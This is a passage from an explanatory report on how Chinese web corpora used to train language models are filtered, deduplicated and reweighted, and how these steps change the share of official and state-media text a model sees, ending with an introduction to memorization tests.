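Neither method shows what makes up the rest of the Chinese text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, measured part of it. Their audit, which appeared in August 2026, covers 11 open Chinese corpora and six yearly snapshots of Common Crawl. It works in four steps:

1. **Sampling:** the researchers take a small part of each corpus, usually about 2% or less, because a full scan would take months.
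2. **Building a vocabulary:** they train a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Their method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from small units and repeatedly joins the neighboring pair that occurs most often. Phrases that a corpus repeats many times can therefore become single long tokens.
3. **Sorting the tokens:** a language model reads internet search results for each token and assigns it to one of six categories: normal content, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video, or anomalous text. It agreed with human experts on 97.32% of test cases.
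4. **Adding up:** the researchers count how often each token occurs and calculate the share of each category. They refer to every category except normal content as pollution.

Pollution, mostly adult content, accounts for 83.38% of the counted tokens in a 2023 release of OSCAR. In mC4 it accounts for 25.41% and is mostly gambling content. In CulturaX, whose builders cleaned and merged these two sources, the figure is 3.36%, and in the cleanest corpora it is below 1%. In the raw Chinese pages of Common Crawl, pollution rose from 35.35% in 2021 to 62.90% in 2023, fell to 34.83% in 2024 and rose to 79.52% in 2026.

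These percentages are useful for comparing corpora but probably overstate how much of each corpus is junk, so spam probably makes up less than four-fifths of the Chinese text in the 2026 crawl. The researchers counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most common Chinese words have one or two, so ordinary prose should contain relatively few tokens that long, while a spam page that repeats the same advertising phrase dozens of times should contain many. Each yearly figure also comes from a sample of a single February crawl.

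The audit has no political category because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, political bias usually depends on the context of a whole sentence, which a list of tokens can't show. The audit therefore counts a party slogan or a phrase from a plenum communiqué as normal content, and a corpus can score as almost perfectly clean even if it contains a great deal of official prose.

Official writing repeats set phrases, so a tokenizer can learn those as long tokens too. Zhang and colleagues have released more than 630,000 tokens with their categories and search results, which other researchers could search for political set phrases. This would show how common these phrases are, but not where they came from, since critics and historians use the same phrases as the party press.

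### How removing spam raises the official share

The token audit matters for official text because its percentage of a corpus can rise when other text is removed. For example, a crawl of 1,000 pages might contain 800 spam pages and 200 clean ones. If four of the clean pages are official articles, official text makes up 0.4% of the crawl. If a filter then removes 790 spam pages and nothing else, the same four articles make up 1.9% of the remaining 210 pages. That share is nearly five times as high, although no official text has been added.

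A filter that removes a fraction *r* of a crawl but none of its official text multiplies the official share by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). Zhang and colleagues' figures give an idea of how large this effect could be for Chinese. The last column below shows how much the share of any clean category would grow if a filter removed only pollution and made each source as clean as CulturaX.

| Source | Clean share of counted tokens | Growth if cleaned to CulturaX's level (96.64% clean) |
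|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 74.59% | 1.3 times |
| Common Crawl, 2021 | 64.65% | 1.5 times |
| Common Crawl, 2023 | 37.10% | 2.6 times |
| Common Crawl, 2026 | 20.48% | 4.7 times |
| OSCAR | 16.62% | 5.8 times |

The growth figures are inferred from the audit, since nobody has measured official text in the same Chinese crawl before and after cleaning. Because the audit counts only long tokens, the true effect on the number of documents is probably smaller. Real filters also remove some clean text. If well-edited official prose passes quality tests more often than forum posts do, its share will rise further, but that share will fall if deduplication removes many of the copies.

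Removing spam doesn't change the ratio of official text to other clean text. In the example, there are 4 official and 196 other clean pages both before and after filtering. A developer who trains once on everything that survives will use the same number of official articles as without the filter. But if the developer has a fixed budget, say 100 billion Chinese tokens, clean text replaces the spam that would have used up much of it, so the developer trains on more official text.

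Large swings in pollution also make it hard to track official text over time. Between 2024 and 2026, the clean share of Common Crawl's Chinese tokens fell from 65% to 20%. If official text stayed at a constant proportion of clean text, its share of the raw crawl would have fallen by more than two-thirds, which could be mistaken for a collapse in official publishing. Readers of the English figures could wrongly conclude that official publishing had grown, because the controlled share of state media jumped when independent publishers withdrew.

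The cleanest Chinese corpora may well contain the highest proportion of official text. CCI3 comes from what its developers consider trusted Chinese internet sources, and its pollution score is only 0.55%. The developers of SkyPile, another Chinese corpus, also removed "sensitive" data, though the term could refer to personal information as much as to politics. Because the Chinese state decides which news sources websites may republish, choosing trusted sources could easily lead developers to choose official ones. This is a guess, since Waight and colleagues' matching study covered only CulturaX.

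### Why the percentages differ

The methods answer different questions, as their results for Chinese show.

| Method | What counts | Chinese result | What it misses | What it includes by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching wording (Waight and colleagues) | Documents that share enough 5-grams with known official articles | 1.64% of CulturaX documents | Paraphrases and official articles outside the two collections | Critical or neutral pages with long official quotations |
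| Counting addresses (Li and colleagues) | Pages on listed state and public media domains | 0.2% of FineWeb2 pages | Copies on all other sites | Foreign and independent outlets, if the aim is to measure Beijing's text |
| Counting tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | Long tokens, sorted by subject | 3.36% pollution in CulturaX | All official text, which counts as normal | Does not apply, since it has no political category |

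The 1.64% and 0.2% figures come from different corpora with different filters and different mixes of crawls, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that there are eight copies of official text on other sites for every one on a state media site. The figures also cover different kinds of pages. The 0.2% includes foreign broadcasters and ordinary articles by state media staff that match no script, while the 1.64% includes pages that belong to no news outlet.

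The matching study provides a better estimate of what an address search misses. If about 12% of its matches came from known government or news domains, a search limited to those domains would have found roughly one match in eight, or about 0.2% of CulturaX's Chinese documents. This agrees with Li and colleagues' 0.2% only by coincidence, because the two studies used different lists of domains and only one examined wording.

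For Chinese, address counts miss most of the official wording that matching can find, but they could come close to the full amount in a country where a few national outlets publish most official news and other websites seldom copy it. Li and colleagues' figures for Belarusian or Khmer might be nearly complete or far too low. Researchers would need collections of official articles in those languages to find out.

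Zhang and colleagues put the Chinese part of CulturaX at 218.62 million documents, about 15% more than the 189.5 million that Waight and colleagues searched. If the additional documents contained no matches, the match rate would be 1.42%, so the difference can't change the result much. If the 3.1 million matching documents were of average length for Chinese documents in CulturaX, they would contain about 3 billion tokens.

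CulturaX and FineWeb2 are both public, so researchers could run the wording match and the address count on the same corpus. This would show how many official pages each method finds that the other misses.

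## How deduplication removes copies and which copies it misses

The 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX that match official wording remained after its builders searched for duplicates. A script that fifty websites print unchanged should therefore appear only once or a few times. But deduplication often misses copies that a website has edited, shortened or placed inside a longer page, and these can still give official wording extra weight in training.

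Developers remove duplicates because repeated text uses up training time and makes a model more likely to memorize passages. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English corpus made from Common Crawl, lists reprinted articles as duplicates, along with template pages and pages the crawler collected more than once.

### Exact copies, near-duplicates and shared passages

In exact deduplication, a program calculates a hash, or short code, from the text of each document and keeps one document for each code. This takes little compute and removes a lot of text. The AI company Reflection reports in *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) that it reduced 245 billion web pages to 97 billion this way. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Their data covers twelve years of crawls, so many of the removed documents were probably the same page collected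 again, not copies on other websites.

Changing a single character in the text produces a different code, so if two newspapers print the same script but the extracted text includes each paper's name, exact deduplication keeps both pages.

Near-duplicate deduplication measures how much wording two documents share and removes one of them if the overlap is large enough. Most corpus builders use MinHash for this. Substring deduplication looks for long passages that occur in more than one place and cuts them out, leaving the rest of the page. It can remove a long quotation from an otherwise original page.

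### How MinHash works

A corpus of 200 million documents contains about 20 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons by reducing each document to a short list of numbers.

The quantity it estimates is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

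The previous section's two sentences about a meeting share two of their eight distinct 5-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, lower than their cosine similarity of 0.4.

With the settings that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, the procedure works as follows:

1. The program lists the distinct 5-grams in each document.
2. It applies 112 hash functions to the list. Each function turns a 5-gram into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that 5-gram. The program keeps only the smallest number from each function, so a document of any length becomes a signature of 112 numbers.
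3. It divides the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers.
4. It looks for documents with the same eight numbers in the same band. Any two such documents become a candidate pair.
5. It joins the pairs into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and B don't match each other.
6. It keeps one document from each cluster and deletes the others.

The signatures work because every 5-gram in the two documents has the same chance of receiving the smallest number. The two documents get the same minimum only if that 5-gram is one they share, so the probability of agreement on any one number equals their Jaccard similarity, *s*. All eight numbers in a band agree with probability s⁸. The probability that at least one of the 14 bands agrees is therefore:

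P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The formula gives a probability of about 0.92 for a similarity of 0.8, 0.56 for 0.7 and only 0.05 for 0.5. The bands produce a fairly steep cutoff without comparing every pair of documents. Penedo and colleagues used the same settings for FineWeb to target documents that are at least 75% similar. At exactly 75%, the probability is 0.77.

FineWeb counts every candidate pair as duplicates, but other developers check the candidates first. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same 14 bands but removes a document only if the similarity estimated from the full signatures is at least 0.8. Reflection compares most candidates by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. With such a check, the formula gives only the chance that the program will examine a pair, and the chance of removal is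 lower.

The choice of n-gram also affects which copies deduplication catches, especially in Chinese. FineWeb2 uses a separate word splitter for each language, while *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses runs of five characters. Changing a two-character Chinese word alters up to five word 5-grams or six character 5-grams. Because a text contains more characters than words, the six character 5-grams are a smaller share of the total, so the change lowers the similarity less.

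### One official article on seven pages

To see what the formula gives for a typical reprint, suppose an official article has 400 words and no repeated 5-grams. The table compares it with seven pages that use its text. The last column gives the cosine similarity, which the CulturaX audit used with a threshold of 0.2.

| Page | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate | Cosine similarity |
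|---|---|---|---|
| The article alone | 1.00 | Certain | 1.00 |
| The article with a 40-word header and footer | 0.91 | Over 99.9% | 0.95 |
| The article after a 100-word local introduction | 0.80 | 92% | 0.89 |
| The article after a 200-word local introduction | 0.66 | 42% | 0.82 |
| The article with 20 separate words changed | 0.60 | 20% | 0.75 |
| The whole article inside a 2,000-word page | 0.20 | About 1 in 30,000 | 0.45 |
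| An 84-word quotation in a 400-word page | 0.11 | About 1 in 3 million | 0.20 |

MinHash is good at catching plain reprints. It also catches most pages that add a short local introduction, but it is more likely to miss a page than catch it if the introduction runs to 200 words. If an editor changes only every twentieth word, the page has about an 80% chance of escaping a match with the original. Chinese newspapers changed official scripts less as the 2010s went on, so later copies should have been easier to remove.

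Clustering catches some pages that a single comparison would miss. Suppose two local papers print the article after different 100-word introductions. Their pages have a similarity of 0.66 to each other, which gives them a 42% chance of matching directly. But each has a 92% chance of matching the plain article, and if both do, all three end up in one cluster. Hundreds of nearly complete reprints create many such connections, so widely reprinted articles should lose a larger share of their copies than articles with only two or three.

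Clustering doesn't help much with quotations. For two texts of equal length without repeated 5-grams, a cosine similarity of *c* corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of c ÷ (2 − c). A pair at the audit's cosine threshold of 0.2 therefore has a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11, and MinHash would almost never remove either page. Two such texts need to share about 81% of their 5-grams to have an even chance of becoming candidates.

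A long page can escape deduplication even if it contains every word of the article, because its other text increases the denominator of its Jaccard similarity. To protect its tests, Reflection searches its training data for test questions using containment, the share of a question's n-grams that occur in a training document. Extra text doesn't lower containment, so the 2,000-word page would score 100% against the official article. But a developer who used containment for ordinary deduplication could lose a long original page because it quotes one article.

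### What CulturaX's builders removed

CulturaX was built from mC4 and OSCAR, neither of which had been cleared of near-duplicate documents. mC4's builders had removed exact copies of documents and lines repeated across documents. For CulturaX, Nguyen and colleagues ran MinHash separately on each language that had more than 100,000 documents after cleaning, using 5-grams and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. They did not run it on the smaller corpora, which kept whatever copies they had.

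For Chinese, MinHash reduced 258.35 million documents to 222.37 million, a cut of 13.9%. Nguyen and colleagues then removed documents with the same web address as another, mainly to catch articles that had changed between crawls. This step left 218.62 million documents and did not remove copies at different addresses.

The 36 million Chinese documents that MinHash removed may include many official reprints. If only a tenth were official, those 3.6 million would outnumber the 3.1 million matches that remained. But the removed documents also include pages that appear in both mC4 and OSCAR, ordinary reposts, and standard website text. Compared with the Chinese share, MinHash removed a smaller share of English documents (7.8%) but a larger share of Japanese ones (16.9%), so the Chinese share isn't high enough to suggest that official reprinting was the main cause.

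There are more than four matches for every article in the two reference collections, so fewer than a quarter of the matches could be single surviving copies of official articles. The rest must be something else, such as excerpts, edited versions, pages that only share stock phrases, or copies that MinHash missed. The true share of single copies is probably even lower, because the newspaper collection may include several versions of the same script and many articles may never have reached the crawl.

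Official wording remained on millions of pages after a fairly strict search for duplicates, which partly answers the objection that deduplication would cancel the effect of reprinting. However, a page with an 84-word quotation adds much less of that wording than a complete reprint does.

### One snapshot or the whole archive

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes another English corpus, reports that Common Crawl's snapshots overlap considerably because the crawler returned to pages that hadn't changed. Whether these repeats remain in a corpus depends on which documents the builders compare.

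For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first looked for duplicate documents across all 96 snapshots. They started with the newest and worked backward, removing up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of them were hardly better than models trained on data with duplicates. The researchers then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, and the second model was better. Much of the kept text was advertising, keyword lists and badly formatted text, perhaps because fewer people copy such material or keep it online.

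The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. They think most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 may do harm. Many official articles with a few dozen copies would fall in the range they think is better left alone.

FineWeb2 instead compared pages across all snapshots within each language. Suppose 50 websites carry an article and a crawler collects all 50 pages in each of 20 snapshots, for a total of 1,000 pages. If all the copies match, FineWeb's method leaves 20 documents and FineWeb2's leaves one. Under FineWeb's method, the article's weight depends on how many snapshots contain it, not on how many websites carry it. Wide reprinting still makes the article likely to appear in more snapshots, because the crawler needs to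 find only one copy each time.

FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot. It contains five snapshots from 2023, so it would keep at most five of the 17 archived copies of RT's "biolabs" article, assuming the copies matched one another. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose builders also deduplicated within each crawl.

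#### How often state media pages recur

The scope of deduplication can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy from each web address in the WorldStateMedia dataset, the number of articles fell from 118 million to 58 million, and almost all of the reduction was in English.

| Source | Scope of original deduplication | Articles before | Articles after | Average copies per address |
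|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (English) | Each snapshot | 79 million | 21 million | 3.8 |
| FineWeb2 (other languages) | All snapshots in a language | 39 million | 37 million | 1.1 |

This contrast is expected given the two methods, although the outlets and languages also differ. Li and colleagues examined 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59% were identical and the rest differed only slightly in headers, footers or layout. A developer who trained on all of FineWeb would therefore use the average English state media page nearly four times.

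These figures measure repeated crawling of the same page, not copying between websites. Removing repeated addresses would leave both a Xinhua article on Xinhua's own site and a word-for-word copy on a portal, because their addresses differ.

The difference in scope also affects the comparison between Chinese outlets' 2.35 million English pages and their 419,000 pages in other languages. If their pages recur at the average rate for each corpus, these counts represent about 625,000 distinct web addresses in English and 400,000 in other languages. That lowers the ratio from more than 5:1 to about 1.6:1, so most of the apparent emphasis on foreign readers could come from the difference in deduplication.

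Deduplication can also hide the official source of a text. If an article appears on one state media site and nine portals, and the program keeps one copy at random, the surviving copy has a 90% chance of carrying a portal's address. A search by web address would then miss the article. FineWeb2's stricter deduplication makes this more likely, which is another reason to treat 0.2% as a low estimate of official text in its Chinese part.

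### Olmo 3's three stages

Few developers describe their deduplication as fully as the Allen Institute for AI, which released the Olmo 3 models along with their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 38.7 billion English web documents and combined all three types of deduplication:

| Stage | What it removes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Documents with identical text | 12.8 billion documents left |
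| Near-duplicate | Nearly identical documents, including copies on other domains with different headers or footers | 9.8 billion documents left |
| Substring | Repeated passages of at least 500 bytes | 14% of the remaining text removed, 9.7 billion documents left |

The near-duplicate stage targets the reprints that matter here, pages that differ from the original only in the text around the article. After MinHash found the clusters, the researchers checked the Jaccard similarity of every pair within each cluster and kept the most recent document.

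But they ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus to make the work manageable, so it couldn't match documents in different parts. If documents were assigned to parts at random, ten slightly different reprints of an article would end up in about nine parts on average, leaving about nine copies. Hundreds of such reprints would leave roughly 32. Identical reprints don't have this problem because exact deduplication covered the whole corpus.

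Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts may miss many copies. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a recreation of RefinedWeb that had been deduplicated in 16 parts. When the researchers ran MinHash again on the whole corpus, it marked another 45% of the documents for removal.

Olmo 3's substring stage can remove repeated text that MinHash misses. Five hundred bytes is about 80 words of English, so the program could cut the official article out of the 2,000-word page in the example, and possibly the 84-word quotation as well. It keeps at least one occurrence of each passage, but not necessarily the one in the original article. It could cut an official statement from a critical essay and leave the criticism, or keep the quotation in the essay and cut the passage from the official page. The researchers also divided the corpus for this stage, into 57 parts, so some repeated passages probably remain.

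Neither FineWeb2 nor CulturaX went through a comparable substring stage. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested several ways of removing lines repeated across snapshots. These methods removed 78% to 85% of the tokens and made the resulting models worse. This gives developers a practical reason to leave some shared passages in place, even if they have never considered official text.

### The same message in different words

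All of these methods compare wording. If a government announces a policy and a thousand local newspapers each report how their own county is carrying it out, the articles may share little more than the policy's name and a slogan. MinHash will keep nearly all of them, so the training data will still contain the same favorable account nearly a thousand times.

Some developers now also look for documents with similar meanings. For CuraWeb, Li, Zhou and colleagues used a model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings after running MinHash. They looked mainly for template pages, such as tax calculators for different places, and for pages that had changed slightly between crawls. Among the pairs with the highest similarity scores, a simple cutoff wrongly treated 37.5% as redundant, according to labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.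 A method that combined evidence from several comparisons reduced this to 28%.

Such methods might merge two rewritten versions of one official announcement. They are much less likely to merge editorials that praise the same leader for different achievements, because those contain different information. Removing such editorials would require deciding how much of one viewpoint a corpus should contain, which is a different task from finding duplicates.

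Deduplication can also miss translations. Nguyen and colleagues and FineWeb2's builders both deduplicated each language separately, so neither team compared a Chinese official statement with its Russian or Arabic translation. If a government publishes a statement in ten languages, at least one copy can therefore remain in each, however strict the deduplication.

Deduplication also removes copies of independent journalism, since newspapers around the world reprint news agency reports and MinHash applies the same rules to them. Official text loses weight relative to other news only if websites copy it more often or more faithfully. For Chinese, both seem likely, given the ten-paper scripts and the official list of sources that websites may republish. To measure the change, researchers would need to match official wording in the same corpus before and after deduplication.

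FineWeb2 could provide part of the answer. It lists the original size of each cluster alongside the document kept from it, partly so that some documents can be repeated in training. Researchers could look up official articles in FineWeb2 and use these sizes to estimate how many pages carried each one before deduplication.

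## When copied documents are given more weight

After deduplication, a developer can repeat some of the remaining documents in training, a practice called upsampling. Some developers decide how often to repeat a document based partly on how many copies it had before deduplication. This restores some of the weight that official text gains from being widely reprinted.

### Why copies might indicate quality

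People tend to copy pages they find useful. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, notes that a well-regarded article may appear on several sites because different users repost it. The idea came partly from FineWeb, where deduplication had kept the worse part of an old snapshot. The report also lists duplicates that have little to do with quality, such as templates that appear millions of times and pages that Common Crawl collected more than once. It concludes that corpus builders should record duplication and use it deliberately.

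*K2-V2* (2025), a report on a later model from the same project, offers some indirect support. Its developers used a small model and a formatting score to select the best English web pages. In the final training mix, documents with at least two copies supply 79% of the text from these pages and 53% of the text from the other web pages. If the developers weighted both groups the same way, the quality selection and the number of copies often favor the same documents.

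This reasoning works less well for state-coordinated media. A newspaper that prints a script on the Publicity Department's orders isn't recommending it, and a Chinese portal can republish news only from approved sources. In a copy count, these reprints count the same as voluntary ones.

### The TxT360 weights

Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *TxT360*, combined 99 Common Crawl snapshots with 14 curated sources, such as court opinions and old books, and removed duplicates across the whole collection. They then repeated documents according to their original number of copies, which produced a corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens. They report that it outperforms FineWeb on several measures. Penedo and colleagues give the weights in their account of FineWeb2:

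| Duplicates found | Times repeated in training | Repetitions per original copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 5 to 100 | 5 | 0.05 to 1 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 to 0.08 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01 |

A document without duplicates appears once. The first two ranges overlap at five copies, which the *K2-V2* data table puts in the lower range. The weights grow much more slowly than the number of copies. A script with 1,000 copies gets a weight of 8, while an article with two copies gets a weight of 3. Mass reprinting therefore counts for much less than in the raw crawl, but for more than after full deduplication.

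*K2-V2* used these weights to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. It describes duplication as only an indirect indicator of quality, and bases the weights on rules of thumb and a few small experiments. Web documents with more than 100 copies, together with the synthetic questions and answers based on them, make up only about 0.4% of the mix, while those with 11 to 100 copies make up about 13%. A script with a few dozen reprints would thus belong to a far larger group than one with hundreds. The mix is mostly English, and the proportions could be quite different in Chinese.

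The same developers found that clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other template text. The TxT360 scheme still gives the highest weight to the largest clusters.

### Rehydration in FineWeb2

Penedo and colleagues object to this feature of the scheme, because they found that the most heavily duplicated documents are generally of lower quality. They also point out that smaller corpora have smaller clusters, so fixed ranges may not suit every language. Their alternative, called rehydration, sets the weights separately for each language:

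1. During deduplication, the program records how many documents were in each cluster.
2. The developers run their quality filters on the documents that remain, and calculate the rejection rate overall and for each cluster size.
3. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10.
4. Every cluster size with a rejection rate above the overall rate gets a weight of 1.
5. The remaining sizes get weights in between, by simple interpolation.

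If the interpolation is linear, the weight for a cluster size with rejection rate *r* is:

weight = 1 + 9 × (*R* − *r*) ÷ (*R* − *m*)

Here *R* is the overall rejection rate and *m* is the lowest rate for any cluster size. Suppose the filters reject 50% of all documents, 30% of those in the cluster size with the lowest rate, and 40% of those with 20 copies. A document with 20 copies then gets a weight of 5.5.

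In French and most other languages the team checked, the filters reject unique documents and extremely repeated ones more often than average, so documents with an intermediate number of copies get the highest weights. What counts as intermediate depends on the size of the corpus.

The team had first trained separate models on documents with different numbers of copies, in nine languages including Chinese. The results agreed closely with the rejection rates, which take much less computation. Rehydration then generally improved the benchmark scores of models with 1.46 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. It helped even in languages where deduplication had brought little or no improvement.

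Rehydration weights a document by the number of copies in its cluster, and the filters it relies on don't check who wrote the text. An official script that passes the filters therefore gets the same weight as a recipe with the same number of copies.

### Selecting copied documents and repeating them

A developer can use copy counts to choose documents without training on any of them more than once. Experiments by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, help separate the effect of choosing documents by copy count from the effect of repeating them in training. They started with a heavily filtered English corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens from the DataComp-LM project, which still contained many near-duplicates. They reduced it to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version.

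| How the researchers reduced the corpus | Average score on 22 tasks | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or dropped whole groups of duplicates, favoring larger groups | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Removed near-duplicates, then sampled | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sampled at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Kept one copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Random sampling did better than full deduplication because a document with many copies is more likely to be selected, while such a small sample rarely includes the same document twice. Keeping only much-copied documents, once each, gave the best average of the four methods, though it discarded over 96% of the documents. The worst method left many duplicates in the training data, and its MMLU score was about what guessing would give. In this corpus, copying was a useful sign of quality, but training on all the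 copies was harmful.

The best result, 46.1, came from ranking each document by the worse of two measures, its copy count and its score from a quality classifier, and then using each of the top documents once. This rule would still favor a widely reprinted official article if the classifier gave its prose a high score.

Repetition makes more sense when good text is scarce. In another test, Fang and colleagues had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates. The best method repeated higher-scoring documents more often, up to five times, and gave an average of 41.2. Using only the top documents, five times each, gave 40.4, as did repeating a wider selection about three times each. The researchers also trained larger models on several passes over whole datasets. With suitable settings, the score was 0.550 after one pass over fresh text, 0.539 after five passes over a fifth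 as much text, and 0.523 after ten passes over a tenth as much. But ten passes over the best tenth of a corpus beat one pass over the entire corpus.

These experiments used English, where good text is relatively plentiful. Developers have a stronger reason to repeat documents in languages with little text, such as Uyghur and Khmer, where state media supplies a large share of the pages. Repeating every document equally would leave that share unchanged, so it would rise only if state media pages were repeated more often than others.

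### Copies as one signal among several

The developers of Olmo 3 regard the number of copies as a weak sign of quality. They also cite evidence that deduplication makes training more efficient and that the benefit of repeating a document falls quickly after a handful of repetitions. They therefore removed as many duplicates as they could, even though this discarded the copy counts. They then used a classifier to sort the web pages on each topic into 20 quality levels and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* shows that Reflection was using the same approach in late 2026. Under this approach, wide reprinting doesn't directly give an article more weight, although copies that deduplication misses can each be repeated.

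Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) argue in *xGen-small Technical Report* that developers who leave deduplication incomplete are implicitly upsampling popular documents. Their own tests suggested that frequently copied documents are often better, though they acknowledge that formal evidence is limited. They record the number of copies and use it as one of many quality signals. They also keep several versions of a near-duplicate document, so that upsampling can draw on different wordings instead of repeating one. For a script that newspapers have edited slightly, this would train the model on several versions of the same official account.

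Nijkamp and colleagues also separately count how many snapshots contain a document, which they call longevity, and how many domains carry it, which they call breadth. A script that appears on 200 portals and disappears within a month has high breadth but low longevity, while an essay that stays on one blog for ten years has high longevity but low breadth. *K2-V2* recommends the number of years a document persists as a simple quality signal. Using longevity alone would reduce the advantage of coordinated reprinting, but it could also penalize critical writing that censors delete soon after publication.

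Copy counts can also reflect how often an archive collects a page. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese built from the national web archive, which collects some news sites every day. Deduplication within each collection removed about 80% of the documents, and the researchers note that repetition is especially common in collections with a lot of news. They store optional weights that increase with the number of copies, up to a limit for very large clusters. A news page could therefore get a higher weight because the archive collected it often, even if no other website had copied it.

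#### Agreement between corpora

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses a related signal, selecting documents that appear in at least two of several existing corpora, on the theory that inclusion in each corpus is independent evidence of quality. For Arabic, the selected documents gave an average benchmark score of 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the best single corpus. The method also matched or beat the best single corpus in Turkish and Hindi.

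These corpora are not very independent of each other, because most of them come from Common Crawl. The largest overlap in Arabic is between C4 and CulturaX, and CulturaX's builders used the multilingual version of C4 as raw material. Some of the agreement between corpora therefore exists because pages were copied from one into another.

Reprinting also makes a text more likely to get several votes. Suppose two corpora each independently have a 5% chance of including any given page. A page with no copies has a 0.25% chance of appearing in both. If 50 websites carry the same article, each corpus has a 92% chance of including at least one copy, and the chance that both do is 85%. In practice the corpora overlap, so a page with no copies would have a higher than 0.25% chance of appearing in both. The researchers tested the method only on general benchmarks, but it could matter for official text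 in Arabic and Turkish, where controlled outlets publish most of the state media pages.

### A script with 200 copies and one critical essay

Suppose a corpus contains 200 nearly identical copies of a scripted article praising a reform and one essay criticizing it. Both texts are the same length and pass the quality filters, and deduplication puts all 200 copies in one cluster. The table shows how often each text appears in training if the developer makes one pass over the resulting data.

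| Treatment | Script | Essay | Script's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Full deduplication | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| TxT360 weights | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Rehydration | 1 to 10 | 1 | 50% to 91% |

The range for rehydration is wide because the script's weight depends on how often the filters reject other documents with about 200 copies in the same language. If the filters reject those documents more often than average, the script gets no extra weight. The essay gets a weight of 1 in most languages because the filters tend to reject unique documents more often than average.

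Weighting documents by their number of copies can make the imbalance much larger when deduplication is incomplete. If editors' changes to the script cause MinHash to split the 200 copies into ten clusters of 20, deduplication leaves ten documents. The TxT360 scheme then repeats each one five times, so the script appears 50 times instead of eight.

The essay could also gain weight if it stays online. If Common Crawl has collected it in 20 snapshots, it counts as 20 copies, and the TxT360 scheme repeats it five times. If the crawler collected each of the script's 200 copies only once, the script's advantage shrinks to eight to five. But if it collected each of them ten times, the script has 2,000 copies and a weight of 10.

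### What general benchmarks don't measure

None of these teams measured how their weights changed the share of official text. They chose their methods mainly by testing models on general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and similar skills. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't measure bias or diversity, and Fang and colleagues warn that repeating or resampling data can contribute to bias. A weighting scheme could improve a model's benchmark scores while making its answers about a government more favorable, and these tests wouldn't detect the change.

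The effect on a whole corpus depends on how much weight official documents get, on average, compared with other documents. About 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents match official wording. If a developer gave these matches twice the average weight of other documents, their share would rise to 3.2%. At five times the weight, it would reach 7.7%. But many of the matches may be excerpts or edited versions with few close copies. If the matches averaged half the weight of other documents as a result, their share would fall to 0.8%.

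Researchers could calculate how much rehydration weighting actually changes the share of official text in FineWeb2's Chinese part. They would match its documents against known official articles, assign each document its rehydration weight, and compare the share before and after weighting.

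## What models memorize from repeated official text

Upsampling and copies that deduplication misses can give official text more weight in a corpus. To find out whether a model retains any of that text, researchers usually test memorization, the model's ability to reproduce a training text from its opening words.

### How a completion test works

Researchers give a model the first part of a known text and compare what it writes next with the real ending. They usually set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, count a completion as exact if every token matches. For near matches they use normalized edit distance:

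distance = number of edits ÷ length of the longer ending

If the two endings are each 20 characters long and differ in five characters, the distance is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. In a similar test, DFRLab got Llama 3.1 to complete an RT article almost word for word.

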